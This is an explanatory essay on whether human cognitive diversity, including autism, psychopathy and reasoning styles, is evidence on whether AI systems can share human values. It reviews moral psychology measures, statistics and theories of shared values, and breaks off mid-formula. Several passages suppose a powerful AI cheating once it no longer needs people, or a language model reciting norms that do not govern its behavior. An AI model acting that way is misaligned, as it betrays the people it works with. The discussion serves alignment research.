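# Human cognitive diversity as evidence on whether different minds can share values

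## The question and how it is measured

People differ in how they perceive, remember, reason and feel. Psychologists call this variation cognitive diversity. It ranges from ordinary habits, such as trusting a first impression or working through a problem on paper, to conditions such as autism that shape a person's whole life. People also differ in their values, or what they consider worth pursuing or protecting. Evidence on how these two kinds of variation relate comes from clinics, surveys, twin studies and, more recently, experiments on artificial intelligence (AI) systems.

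Suppose that Ruth and Omar each find a lost wallet. Ruth hands hers in because she pictures the owner's panic. Omar doesn't picture this, but he hands his in because he follows a rule that lost property goes back to its owner. They reason differently but reach the same verdict. Helen and Piet also find wallets, and both decide by adding up the gains and losses and picking the better total. But Helen counts the owner's loss as well as her own gain, while Piet counts only what happens to himself, and he keeps the cash because nobody saw him pick it up.

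Both pairs are possible, so neither answers the question of whether real people who reason differently also tend to value different things.

The answer matters for AI because engineers now build capable systems that work differently from brains. Developers make a large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, by adjusting billions of numerical weights until it predicts text well, then training it further to shape its behavior. The model has never had a body or a childhood. Alignment, the effort to make an AI system pursue what people want or value, looks easier if very different systems can arrive at the same values, and harder if human agreement depends on the kind of brain people share. Psychologists have measured values more extensively in humans than in any other minds, so human differences are an obvious place to look for evidence, although even people with the most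 unusual brains still have human ones.

### Thinking differently and caring differently

Minds differ cognitively in how they represent the world or reason about it, and motivationally in what they find rewarding, distressing or worth acting on. Ruth and Omar differ mainly in cognition, though Ruth's picture of the owner presumably also upsets her, which is partly a motivational difference. Helen and Piet differ in motivation. Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2015), in *‘Utilitarian’ judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern*, draw the same contrast between an egoist and a utilitarian, someone who holds that we should maximise the total welfare of everyone. Both weigh harms against benefits, and both tend to regard common moral rules as conventions to follow only when doing so serves their aims, but they disagree about whose good counts.

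Better information or more careful thought can close a cognitive gap, but neither helps Piet, who already knows that the owner will be upset.

The everyday word "empathy" covers two different things. Theory of mind, often labelled cognitive empathy in questionnaires, is the ability to work out what others believe, intend or feel. Affective empathy is responding to another's feelings with a fitting emotion, such as concern at their distress. *The relationship between psychopathy and autism* reviews a proposal that autistic people struggle with cognitive but not affective empathy, while people with psychopathy show the reverse. If this is even roughly right, comparing the two groups is close to a natural experiment on whether values depend more on understanding other people or on caring about them.

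### What it means to share a value

Two people may share a value in any of three senses. They may make the same judgements about cases, such as that keeping a lost wallet is wrong. They may state the same priorities when asked, such as ranking honesty above wealth. Or the same considerations may move them to act, so that both hand in the wallet even when no one is watching.

People can agree in one of these senses without agreeing in another. Kahane and colleagues mention people who eat meat despite thinking it wrong. Psychopathy may be a more extreme case. *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) surveys research on psychopathy, including the view of some researchers that psychopathic people know right from wrong but do not care. If they are right, a psychopathic person could make the same moral judgements as other people without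 being motivated by them. Conduct is still decent evidence of belief. As Kahane and colleagues point out, someone who gives away a great deal of money for no personal benefit is unlikely to think that doing so is deeply wrong.

People judging an action may also be reporting what others think instead of their own view. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of dilemma research, describes an experiment in which some participants said whether they personally found an action acceptable and others said whether society would. Comparing their answers distinguishes ignorance of a norm from indifference to it. The risk of mistaking knowledge of a norm for commitment to it is greater with a language model, which has been trained on a vast record of what people condemn and can repeat a norm whether or not it governs the model's behavior.

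A harder test of shared values is whether the agreement would survive reflection. Suppose Ruth and Omar learn that the wallet's owner stole the cash that morning. Under Omar's rule about owners, the cash should now go to the victim of the theft, while Ruth may or may not still feel for the man who lost the wallet. They might have agreed only because the original case was easy. Reflection can also remove a disagreement, when one party had a fact wrong or had overlooked something both of them care about. This sense of sharing values arguably matters most for AI, because a capable system will meet cases that nobody discussed with it beforehand. Psychologists have the least to offer on it, since nearly all of their instruments record an answer only once.

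### The instruments

**Sacrificial dilemmas** are test cases in which harming one person would save several. In the "switch" version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless the participant diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the "footbridge" version, the only way to save the five is to push a heavy man into the trolley's path. Most people find the switch more acceptable than the push, though the death toll is the same. Researchers label acceptance of the sacrifice "utilitarian" and refusal "deontological", after the branch of ethics based on duties. Kahane and colleagues gave participants four dilemmas of the footbridge type. For each one, participants answered a yes-or-no question about what one should do and rated how wrong the sacrifice would be on a five-point scale.

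These dilemmas measure people's judgements about cases but not their reasons. Someone may endorse the push because they want to save as many people as possible, because they have only a weak aversion to hurting anyone, or because they care little about moral rules in general. *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* therefore treats a permissive attitude to harm and impartial concern for everyone as separate dimensions. The wording of the question also matters, because "should you push?" invites a judgement, while "would you push?" invites a prediction about oneself, which is closer to motivation but still only a self-report. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* relies on this distinction in its title.

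Marshall and colleagues also cover an older tradition, the Defining Issues Test, which grew out of Lawrence Kohlberg's theory of moral development. Participants read stories, such as one about a man who could steal a drug to save his dying wife, and rank the reasons that bear on the decision. A high score reflects a preference for broad ethical principles over self-interest or convention, and a person can get one whichever way they decide. The test measures how people argue about values more than which values they hold.

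**Vignettes that cross intention with outcome** vary what a character believes separately from what happens. *Mind attribution is for morality* (Young and Waytz, 2013) gives the standard example. Grace, on a tour of a chemical factory, spoons white powder into a co-worker's coffee. In one version the powder is poison, but Grace believes it is sugar because it is labelled "sugar". Changing the label and the powder independently produces four stories.

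| | Co-worker is unharmed | Co-worker dies |
|---|---|---|
| Grace thinks the powder is sugar | Neutral act | Accidental harm |
| Grace thinks the powder is poison | Attempted harm | Intended harm |

In *Impaired theory of mind for moral judgment in high-functioning autism*, Moran, Young and colleagues (2011) used 24 stories, six of each of four types, and participants rated each action from 1 (completely forbidden) to 7 (completely permissible). *Preserved intention understanding during moral judgments in schizophrenia* reports on a German version with the same layout. Most adults rate attempted harm as worse than accidental harm, so they give more weight to what a person believed than to what happened.

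The accidental-harm judgement, how wrong a person finds harm done with innocent intent, gets most of the attention because the belief favours a lenient judgement and the outcome a harsh one. A harsh judgement can have several sources. A reader may lose track of what Grace believed, or may know it but fail to use it in judging her. According to Young and Waytz, five-year-olds can say where someone with a false belief will look for a hidden object, yet still judge an accident as harshly as a deliberate harm. Both failures would be cognitive differences. But a reader may also think Grace careless for trusting a label in a chemical factory, or may sincerely hold that causing a death is bad whatever one meant, which is a value. Moran and colleagues accept that their task has no correct answers.

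Graham, Haidt and Nosek's **Moral Foundations Questionnaire** (2008) measures the priority people say they give to five kinds of moral concern: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity (which Graham, Haidt and Nosek call "purity"). In one half, respondents rate how relevant considerations such as "whether or not someone was cruel" are when they decide what is right. In the other half, they agree or disagree with statements such as "chastity is an important and valuable virtue". Each kind of concern has six items scored from 0 to 5, so its total runs from 0 to 30. The average politically moderate American scores 20.2 on care, 20.5 on fairness, 16.0 on loyalty, 16.5 on authority and 12.6 on sanctity. Two extra items, one of them about being good at math, identify respondents who are not paying attention.

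The second half of the questionnaire is meant to elicit judgements about specific contexts. *Moral foundations theory and the narrative self* objects that the items are general statements. That seems right for most of them, though the item about a soldier who disagrees with an order is closer to a specific case. A more serious problem is whether a score of 20 means the same thing in two countries, a property statisticians call measurement invariance. In *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic), Atari, Haidt and colleagues (2023) cite a 27-country test that a short form of the questionnaire failed. Their revised version, developed with data from 25 populations, splits fairness into equality and proportionality, the idea that rewards should match contributions.

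**Schwartz's ten basic values** include more than moral values. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz defined values as beliefs about desirable ends that apply across situations, guide choices and are ranked by importance. His ten are conformity, tradition, benevolence (the welfare of people close to us), universalism (the welfare of all people and of nature), self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power and security. He arranged them in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones, such as power and universalism, on opposite sides. According to GESIS, a German social science institute, respondents to the European Social Survey's version hear 21 short portraits of people and rate how similar each person is to them on a six-point scale.

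Some respondents call every portrait "very much like me". To correct for this, researchers subtract each person's average across all 21 items from their score for each value. A raw 5 on benevolence becomes +1 for someone who averages 4 and zero for someone who averages 5. The centred score therefore measures stated priorities, meaning how much a value matters to a person relative to their other values. It cannot show that one person cares more than another about everything.

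None of these instruments directly measures what moves people to act. Questionnaires on empathic concern measure the emotional side of motivation by self-report. Kahane and colleagues asked participants to imagine an unexpected bonus and say how much of it they would donate. Real sacrifices are better evidence, and *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* draws on research with people who gave a kidney to a stranger, but few studies have sacrifices that large to observe.

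### Reading the numbers

Studies that compare two groups often report a standardized difference, *d*: the gap between the two means divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals spread around their group's mean. By convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the proportion the curves have in common is

overlap = 2Φ(−|*d*|/2)

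where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. R Documentation's *cohen.d*, a manual page for statistical software, gives the formula, and a sketch makes it plain. The curves cross halfway between the means, at a distance of *d*/2 from each, and the common area consists of the two tails that reach past the crossing point. For *d* = 0.5, Φ(−0.25) is about 0.40, and doubling it gives 80%. The same steps give 92% for *d* = 0.2 and 69% for *d* = 0.8, so even a "large" difference leaves most of the two distributions in common.

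Hanel, Maio and Manstead (2018), in *A New Way to Look at the Data*, want researchers to report such figures routinely. In one of their examples, Yemenis trust science more than Americans do, with *d* = 0.51. A gap that large would arise by chance alone less than once in 10,000 times, yet the two groups' responses overlap by 80%. Because *d* depends on spread, it can also be large when both groups are on the same side of an issue on average. India and Libya differ by *d* = 1.60 on trust in science, an overlap of only 42%, though people in both countries on average trust it.

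High overlap can also hide differences at the extremes, which matter most for some purposes. At *d* = 0.5, 2.3% of the lower group score more than two standard deviations above that group's mean, compared with 6.7% of the higher group. Small gaps also add up across scales, so two groups that overlap by 80% on each of ten uncorrelated scales overlap by only about 43% on the ten taken together.

Studies that follow a trait across many people report a correlation, *r*, which runs from −1 through 0 (no linear relationship) to 1. Squaring it gives the variance explained, the share of the differences between people on one measure that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for. In Kahane and colleagues' data, endorsing the sacrifice and rating it as wrong correlated at −0.68. Two ways of scoring the same dilemmas therefore had only 46% of their variance in common, which makes an *r*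 of 0.3 (9%) between a thinking style and a value look less weak. For two groups of equal size, a *d* of 0.5 corresponds to an *r* of about 0.24, or 6%.

Noisy measures shrink correlations. If two scales each have a reliability of 0.6, where 1 would mean no random error, a true correlation of 0.5 will be measured as 0.3. Atari and colleagues report that the original moral foundations scales often fall below the conventional reliability threshold of 0.70, so a weak correlation with them may partly reflect their low reliability. A correlation also describes only the range of people in the sample, and it may not hold over a wider range. This problem is called range restriction.

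Last, a study can find "no significant difference" between groups that do differ, especially if its samples are small. A significance test checks whether a gap as large as the observed one would be surprising if the true gap were zero, and in a small sample only a large gap would be. Moran and colleagues compared 13 autistic adults with 15 non-autistic adults and found no reliable difference on three of their four story types. With groups of that size, a true difference of *d* = 0.5 would reach significance only about one time in four. Even if the two averages had been identical, the data would have been compatible with a true gap of up to about three-quarters of a standard deviation in either direction. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference, a study needs 26 people per group at *d* = 0.8, 64 at 0.5 and 394 at 0.2, according to SPSS Tutorials' *Cohen’s D is the difference between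 2 means*.

To support a claim of similarity, researchers can run an equivalence test. They choose in advance the largest difference they would consider trivial, say *d* = 0.3, then check whether the data rule out a larger difference in either direction. This takes about 190 people per group even when the true difference is zero, far more than most clinical studies recruit. Journals also favor findings of difference. By Hanel and colleagues' account, over 90% of published findings in psychology describe significant differences, so many results that might have pointed to similarity were never published.

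## Theories of why human values are shared

Several theories explain why people's values might be alike, and they have different implications for a mind that lacks some human feature. The broadest comes from evolutionary biology and covers all of human psychology, including values.

### The argument for a common human design

Complex adaptations are features, such as eyes, that consist of many interdependent parts and arose by natural selection. Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual*, argue that all normal humans have nearly the same complex adaptations, in the mind as well as the body. The reason is that sexual reproduction gives each child a random half of each parent's genes, so genes that only work together would soon be separated unless almost everyone carried all of them.

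Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Psychological Unity of Humankind*, makes the same case with arithmetic. Suppose an adaptation needs six genes, and 10% of people carry each one, independently. The chance that a person has all six is 0.1⁶, or one in a million, so selection would hardly ever have a working copy to act on. For *n* genes, each with frequency *p*, the chance is *pⁿ*, which falls quickly as *n* grows, even when *p* is high. If an adaptation needs 100 genes and 99% of people carry each of them, only about 37% of people have the full set. At 99.9%, about 90% do. Tooby and Cosmides think a complex organ system takes hundreds or thousands of genes, so those genes have to be close to universal.

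Yudkowsky says that gene A must become nearly universal before selection strongly favours a gene B that depends on it. A commenter on his essay objects that B can spread while only 20% of people carry A, as long as it does no harm in the other 80%. Selection for B is then a fifth as strong, which may still be enough. This seems right, and it means that new adaptations can begin to form earlier than Yudkowsky allows. But it doesn't support the view that two complex designs coexist in one population, because sexual reproduction would still break up both.

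Men and women carry nearly all the genes for both sexes' designs, so although they differ in whole systems of organs, they are only an apparent counterexample. A gene on the Y chromosome determines which set of genes becomes active. In alligators, the temperature of the egg determines this instead.

People with the same design can still turn out very differently. Tooby and Cosmides distinguish innate psychology (the mental machinery that genes build) from manifest psychology (how a person thinks and behaves). A child who grows up amid violence may become aggressive while a child in a peaceful society does not, because the same mechanism responds to different surroundings. Genes can also alter a mechanism's settings. Everyone may have the same mechanism for aggression, for example, while some people inherit a lower threshold for it (a "shorter fuse").

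Tooby and Cosmides suspect that much of this genetic variation is a by-product of disease. Parasites adapt to the proteins they meet most often, so people with unusual proteins have an advantage. Tooby and Cosmides compare this to three houses with the same layout, one of wood, one of brick and one of stone. Termites from the wooden house can't eat the other two, but people can live the same way in all three.

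The distinction between machinery and settings also affects how to interpret heritability, the share of the differences between people that genetic differences account for. Having two legs has a heritability of about zero because almost everyone has two, although genes build legs. A heritable value is therefore not evidence that people have different machinery, and it may not even reflect different settings. If everyone follows the rule "be aggressive when it works", strong people will be more aggressive than weak ones, and aggression will be heritable because strength is.

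Yudkowsky also argues that humans would fill only a tiny dot on a map of all possible minds, while AI systems could be almost anywhere on it. Evolution can only make small changes to a working human design, whereas an engineer can change many parts of a machine at once. People usually predict one another by imagining themselves in the other's place, which works because their minds are built similarly. Yudkowsky thinks this method will fail for AI, and criticizes films in which a calm AI gets angry under stress and makes an angry human face.

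The number of possible minds is a good reason to distrust any claim about what all minds must want. About 2 to the power of a trillion designs fit into a trillion bits, and each is a possible exception. But this number can't be used to predict which minds engineers will build, because engineers don't choose designs at random. For example, they train language models to imitate human writing.

### The case for diversity

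Sotala (2010) replies to this view in *The Psychological Diversity of Mankind* by summarizing Gregory Cochran and Henry Harpending's book *The 10,000 Year Explosion*. Cochran and Harpending accept that the 50,000 years since humans began to leave their ancestral environment is probably too short for new complex adaptations, but argue that small changes spread much faster and can have large effects. Ancient skeletons suggest that 8,000 years ago nobody in central or northern Europe had the gene for digesting milk in adulthood, and about 80% of people there have it now. A Russian scientist bred friendly foxes from wild ones in only forty years.

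The foxes are the more relevant case for values, because they show that selection can change how an animal responds to others without giving it a new kind of brain. But a breeder who chooses which foxes mate exerts far more selection pressure than most human populations have faced. The book's claims about human minds are also much less well supported than its claims about milk. For instance, it suggests that life under strong rulers made farming peoples more submissive. Its main evidence is that rulers killed rebels, but this would also teach people to submit without changing anyone's genes.

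Dean (2012) argues in *Evolution and Moral Diversity* that selection preserved several psychological types within a population, each inclined towards particular moral attitudes, because our ancestors' social environments varied too much for any single type to do best in all of them. It could do so through frequency dependence, where a type does better the rarer it is.

The standard example is a game between "hawks", who fight over a resource, and "doves", who back down. Say the resource is worth 4 points and losing a fight subtracts 10 points. Two hawks fight and average −3 each, two doves share and get 2 each, and a hawk who meets a dove takes all 4. When 10% of the population are hawks, a hawk averages 3.3 per encounter and a dove 1.8, so hawks spread. When 70% are hawks, the averages are −0.9 and 0.6, so hawks decline. The population settles at 40% hawks, which is the value of the resource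 divided by the points lost in a defeat.

But the same balance can arise if everyone has the same psychology and plays hawk 40% of the time, so the mathematics can't show that distinct types exist. Tooby and Cosmides set three conditions for believing in such types, which Dean's moral types would also have to meet. Several traits must vary together, the combination must make sense as a strategy (large, strong people being the aggressive ones, for example), and each type's advantage must shrink as it becomes common, in a way that predicts the observed proportions. In 1990 they knew of no personality trait that met all three.

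### Where the two sides conflict

In much of this dispute, the two sides are describing different levels of the mind. Both can accept that humans share the same complex machinery, since Dean's types may differ only in their settings or in a simple genetic switch. Both also accept that settings vary, but Tooby and Cosmides attribute the variation mostly to noise, while Dean attributes it to selection.

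They also disagree about exceptions. Yudkowsky allows only one, that selection may give men and women different emotional makeups. Tooby and Cosmides accept that a trait can differ usefully between people if it depends on one or a few genes. Another commenter on Yudkowsky's essay points out that some male giant cuttlefish pass themselves off as females to get near mates. If two strategies can coexist among male cuttlefish, Yudkowsky's rule is probably too strict.

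The settings of people's psychological machinery may matter more to their values than the machinery itself. The capacity for pity may be universal, as one critic of the essay notes, while the amount of pity people feel varies greatly and may be nil in psychopathy. Piet, who kept the wallet, could have the same machinery as Helen, with his concern for strangers set close to zero. Even identical settings can lead to conflict. Two parents who each put their own child first have the same psychology, but they want different children to get the last place at a school.

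Yudkowsky's claim about the space of possible minds holds despite the differences among people. In a 2012 discussion of the essay, a commenter points out that human minds would fill only a small part of that space even if the strongest claims about differences between sexes, races and cultures were all true. But that small part can still include both egoists and altruists. To know whether a new kind of mind would share human values, we need to know why people agree on the values they share.

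### Inborn social drives

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks the main source of shared human values is a small set of inborn drives. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2024) divides the brain into two parts. One part, which includes the cortex, starts with little content and learns from experience. The other, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains fixed circuits that reward or punish what the learning part does. Computer scientists call this reinforcement learning, and the rule that assigns rewards is the reward function. Some of these circuits make pain bad and eating when hungry good, and Byrnes proposes that others respond to other people's feelings.

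Every brain develops its own patterns for ideas such as "my friend is sad", so genes can't specify in advance which pattern a fixed circuit should reward. Byrnes suggests that simple inborn detectors first respond to faces, voices and gaits, and signal that another person is present. The brain then learns which thoughts go with this signal, so that just thinking of an absent friend can trigger it. When the signal fires, attention shifts briefly away from one's own bodily feelings. Any emotion the cortex represents at that moment is therefore likely to be the friend's, and the circuit can make the friend's joy pleasant and distress unpleasant.

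In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes (2025) uses the term Sympathy Reward for our tendency to feel good when a friend feels good and bad when a friend suffers. When the friend is also thinking about us, the same circuit produces Approval Reward, which makes us want people we admire to think well of us. According to Byrnes, this is why people follow norms and take pride in doing so even when alone. With enemies the response reverses, and their suffering becomes pleasant.

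Byrnes is very confident about the two-part division of the brain but describes the specific social circuits as speculative, and the cell groups that would run them are still hypothetical. The theory also explains some disagreement. If another person's suffering is unpleasant to us, we can get relief by helping, by looking away, or by deciding that the sufferer hardly counts as a person. Two people with the same drives may therefore differ in whom they care about.

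*6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (Byrnes, 2025) argues that an AI system based on reinforcement learning would have no Approval Reward unless programmers put it there, which they don't yet know how to do. Language models, by contrast, behave to some extent as if they had it, because they imitate people who do. Byrnes takes no side on whether this behavior will last as the models become more capable.

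### Shard theory

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's shard theory gives experience a larger role. A "shard" is a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in certain situations, and a person's values are a collection of shards. *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a 2022 summary from CHAI, the research center where Turner worked, gives friendship as an example. Someone sees a friend smile, and an inborn reward circuit fires. The brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to visit or to tell a joke. This creates a "friendship-shard" that pushes the person towards spending time with the friend whenever the friend is near. On this theory, people end up with similar values because they have similar reward circuits and experiences.

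In a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, Pope says that genes shape the cortex's initial structure but this structure contains little information about behavior. If so, genes could hardly specify a value such as loyalty directly in it. Critics reply that genes also build hearts and retinas without access to the finished organ, and some add that values are more heritable in twin studies than they should be if the theory were true.

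Byrnes has a similar picture of learning but finds shard theory unsatisfying as an explanation of why people are not ruthless. *Social drives 1* argues that a desire lasts only while it keeps predicting reward. A person who cared about a friend only because visits had brought treats would stop caring once the treats stopped. Lasting concern would therefore need a reward that responds to the friend's feelings. *The sweet lesson of neuroscience*, an essay in Asterisk, also suggests that evolution gave the brain many highly specific training signals. The more specific these signals are, the less a developer can expect human values to emerge from a few crude rewards and a lot of experience.

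### Upbringing and culture

A simpler explanation is that people learn values from those around them. This explains agreement within a society more easily than agreement between societies. But some experiences are common to all societies. Infants depend on adults for years, and children have to get along with other people. In *Evolution, Child Raising and Compassionate Morality*, Narvaez (2017) argues that humans inherit a capacity for compassion and cooperation, but that it develops properly only if children receive the kind of care in which it evolved.

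Culture can't be the whole explanation, because children need some inborn way of absorbing it. Tooby and Cosmides discuss the claim that girls learn how to behave by watching their parents. For this to work, girls must have an inborn tendency to copy their mothers more than their fathers.

Culture may also determine how a thinking style affects values. In the comments on Sotala's post, one person suggests that Asperger's syndrome, now diagnosed as autism, attracts people to consequentialism, the view that only outcomes matter morally. Another replies that it attracts them to any consistent system with clear axioms, which was theology in the Middle Ages and is consequentialism now. Neither offers data, but on the second view, a cognitive difference affects how strictly people apply a principle, and they get the principle itself from their culture.

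### Cooperation among equals

The anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry argues in his theory of morality-as-cooperation that moral rules solve problems that arise wherever people live together, so different societies arrive at similar rules. He lists seven such rules: helping family, helping one's group, returning favors, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing things fairly and respecting property.

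A simple model shows why the balance of power matters. Two people deal with each other repeatedly, and each gains 3 per round while both cooperate. A cheat gains 5 once, but the victim then stops cooperating, and the cheat gains only 1 in each later round. If the chance of another round is *w*, cooperating is worth 3/(1 − *w*) in total and cheating is worth 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Cooperating is worth at least as much as cheating when *w* is at least 0.5.

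Now suppose one of them is strong enough to take 3 per round even after the other stops cooperating. The required *w* rises to 1, so the stronger one does better by cheating unless the relationship is certain to last forever. A self-interested AI system that no longer needed people would be in this position.

The theory is less bleak if cooperation shaped human emotions in the past and those emotions now work without the incentive. Byrnes (2026), in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, presents this open question as a debate between an optimist and a pessimist. The pessimist says that honesty depends on at least a faint fear of getting caught, which a vastly superior AI wouldn't have. The optimist answers that people take pride in honesty itself, and may even care how they would look to a cartoon character, who can never find out. Byrnes ends up thinking that such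 motives can survive extreme differences in power, but only under the right conditions. Evidence from people with great power and no fear of exposure would settle the question, but it is hard to study them without taking away their privacy.

### Convergence through reasoning

Moral rationalists, most famously Immanuel Kant, hold that people can discover what is right by reasoning, much as they discover mathematical truths. If so, humans and any other minds that can reason would share values to the extent that they reason well.

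But mathematicians who start from different axioms can reach different theorems, and Helen and Piet start from different views about whose good counts. A rationalist therefore has to find a mistake in Piet's reasoning. One possible mistake is that he treats his own interests as special but can't name a relevant difference between himself and the wallet's owner. Piet can reply that he never claimed to be special, that he just wants the money, and that he doesn't need a justification others would accept. Rationalists and their critics disagree mainly about whether Piet has made an error or only revealed what he cares about.

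Byrnes sides with the critics. According to *Social drives 1*, people judge a moral principle by whether it appeals to them when they think about it, and its appeal comes largely from sympathy and the wish for approval. *6 reasons* applies the same idea to how people reflect on their desires. People may want candy and wish they didn't, and Byrnes thinks this wish usually comes from caring what people they admire would think. Without a similar drive, an AI system that reflected on its goals would mostly get better at pursuing them.

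Many AI researchers accept the orthogonality thesis, that a system of any intelligence could have almost any goal. Pope doubts it, arguing that goals are products of training and that there may be no way to train a system towards an arbitrary goal. This gives rationalists little reassurance, since the goals that training does produce could still be bad.

A modest rationalism is easier to defend. It holds that if people already have the same basic concerns, reasoning can bring them closer together by correcting their factual errors and inconsistencies. Something other than reasoning must then explain why people share those concerns.

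### What the explanations predict

The table sets out what to expect if each explanation were the main one.

| Explanation | People who reason differently | People whose emotions differ | People from different cultures | AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inborn social drives | Similar values, if they can tell what others feel | Different values, especially where sympathy is weak | Same basic concerns, but different norms and limits on who counts | Similar values only with similar drives, or perhaps through imitating people |
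| Shard theory | Similar values after similar rewards and experiences | Different values, because different things are rewarding | Similar values where experiences are similar | Values depend on rewards and training experience |
| Upbringing and culture | Similar values within a culture | Same stated values, perhaps with weaker motivation | Large differences | Training on human culture passes on its values, including its disagreements |
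| Cooperation among equals | Similar values, if they can foresee the cost of cheating | Similar conduct while others can punish them | Same core rules in a different order of priority | Cooperation while the system needs people, and afterwards only if the motive has become independent |
| Reasoning | Better reasoners agree more | Similar judgements, if reasoning is intact | Differences shrink with information and reflection | Capable systems converge, however they work |

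These explanations are compatible. For example, sympathy may have evolved because of pressure to cooperate, so evidence that sympathy matters does not count against Curry's theory. The implications for AI depend mainly on what sustains human values now. If sympathy sustains them, an AI without sympathy may lack human values even if it faces the same problems of cooperation that humans once did.

The kind of value researchers measure also affects which explanations they can tell apart. Suppose people with little sympathy judge moral cases just as others do. This would count against sympathy as the source of moral judgements, but it would fit both reasoning and culture, since a person can work out a rule or pick it up from others. If the same people broke the rule whenever nobody was watching, sympathy could still be why others keep it. Agreement between cultures is even less decisive, because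 every explanation except the cultural one predicts a good deal of it.

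## Comparisons of neurodivergent and neurotypical people

Autism is a developmental condition that involves differences in social communication along with repetitive or restricted behavior and interests. Most clinical research on how unusual minds make moral judgements has focused on autism. This research bears on shared values only if autistic and non-autistic people think differently, and the evidence that they do is weaker than the popular image of the coldly logical autistic person implies.

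### Whether autistic people reason differently

Many psychologists divide thinking into intuition, which is fast and effortless, and deliberation, which is slow and effortful. The Cognitive Reflection Test uses questions that tend to prompt a wrong intuitive answer, which people can correct by deliberating. In one question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

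*Enhanced rationality in autism spectrum disorder* (Rozenkrantz, D'Mello and Gabrieli, 2021) argues that autistic people do better on such questions and are less prone to several other common errors. For example, most people would rather "keep $30 of $50" than "lose $20 of $50", although the two are identical. This preference is much weaker in autistic people, who are also less likely to let money they can't get back influence which of two trips they cancel.

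The studies behind the claim about deliberation were mostly small. *Reasoning on the Autism Spectrum* compared 17 autistic males with 18 others, and measured autistic traits in 95 people from the general population. It reported a consistent bias towards deliberation. *Thinking, fast and slow on the autism spectrum*, with 74 young autistic people and 132 controls, also found more deliberative and fewer intuitive answers in the autistic group.

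But people with higher general cognitive ability also do better on the Cognitive Reflection Test, so a difference between groups may have nothing to do with autism. *Rethinking Fast and Slow Processing in Autism* (Taylor, Farmer and colleagues, 2022) reports four studies that measured this ability. The first three, with 199, 396 and 397 participants, looked at autistic traits in people recruited without regard to diagnosis. The fourth compared 200 autistic with 200 non-autistic adults. In the first study, cognitive ability strongly predicted the number of correct answers (standardized coefficient 0.67), while the coefficient for autistic traits was 0.08, too small to distinguish from zero. Across all four studies, the only difference that autism itself predicted was that autistic people rated themselves as less intuitive.

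Bastan, Beck and Surtees (2024), in *Autistic people differ from non-autistic people subjectively, but not objectively*, found much the same in 24 autistic and 24 non-autistic adults matched for age, gender and non-verbal ability. The autistic group rated their own intuition at 57 out of 100 on average, and the comparison group at 73. This difference is large (*d* = 1.01), but the two groups' scores still overlap by about 61%. Self-rated deliberation was almost the same in both groups. On an updated reflection test, the autistic group gave more of the intuitive wrong answers, with a median of 4 out of 7 compared with 2 for the non-autistic group. This is the opposite of what the enhanced-rationality view predicts, but the sample is too small and the *p*-value (0.039) too close to 0.05 to base a new theory on the result.

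The same participants also read about two children and chose which was morally better or worse. Each child had a good or bad character and then behaved well or badly. When one child had the better character but the other behaved better, there was no right answer. Participants went by behavior in 74% of these cases, and the groups did not differ reliably on the task as a whole. With 24 people in each group, that result is compatible with a true difference of up to about 0.6 standard deviations.

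Autistic people call themselves unintuitive, but their test answers don't support this description. To explain this mismatch, Bastan and colleagues suggest that some may have absorbed the stereotype that autistic people are overly logical. Others may be thinking of fast-moving social situations, which a written test does not reproduce. Autistic and non-autistic people may also understand words such as "hunches" and "gut feelings" differently.

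Autism is poor evidence about how a more deliberate thinking style affects values, because autistic and non-autistic people may hardly differ in thinking style outside questionnaires. The evidence that they differ in theory of mind is better. Rosenthal, Hutcherson and colleagues (2019) found that autistic adults could keep track of what other people believed but were worse at using those beliefs to learn what the people intended. If values depend on understanding others, this difference should affect people's values.

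### Moral priorities

Empathizing–systemizing theory describes people along two dimensions. Empathizing combines theory of mind with affective empathy, and systemizing is the drive to analyse or build rule-based systems. On average, autistic people lean towards systemizing. The psychologists Simon Baron-Cohen and Jonathan Haidt have both suggested that either dimension can lead people to morality. For example, one person might avoid hurting others because their pain is upsetting, and another because a rule forbids it.

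For *Moral foundations in autistic people and people with systemizing minds* (2024), Greenberg, Holt and colleagues gave the Moral Foundations Questionnaire to 307 autistic and 415 non-autistic adults. They expected the autistic adults to score the same on care, because autistic people's affective empathy is intact, and higher on fairness, because fairness is a matter of rules. They expected them to score lower on loyalty, authority and sanctity, the foundations that bind groups together, because autistic people are more often socially isolated.

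Autistic and non-autistic people of the same sex did not differ significantly on care. Autistic women scored higher than non-autistic women on fairness and lower on loyalty and authority, while autistic men did not differ significantly from non-autistic men on any foundation. The women's differences are about 0.35, 0.33 and 0.28 standard deviations when converted from the published test statistics, so the two groups' scores overlap by about 86% even where the difference is largest. The contrast between the sexes may be weaker than these results suggest, because the men's difference on fairness was in the same direction and narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.08, *d* of about 0.22).

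The result on care matters most here, since care is where one would expect trouble if concern for others depended on reading their minds. Greenberg and colleagues do not calculate how large a difference their result excludes, but their figures allow an approximate answer. For two groups,

*d* = *t* × √(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)

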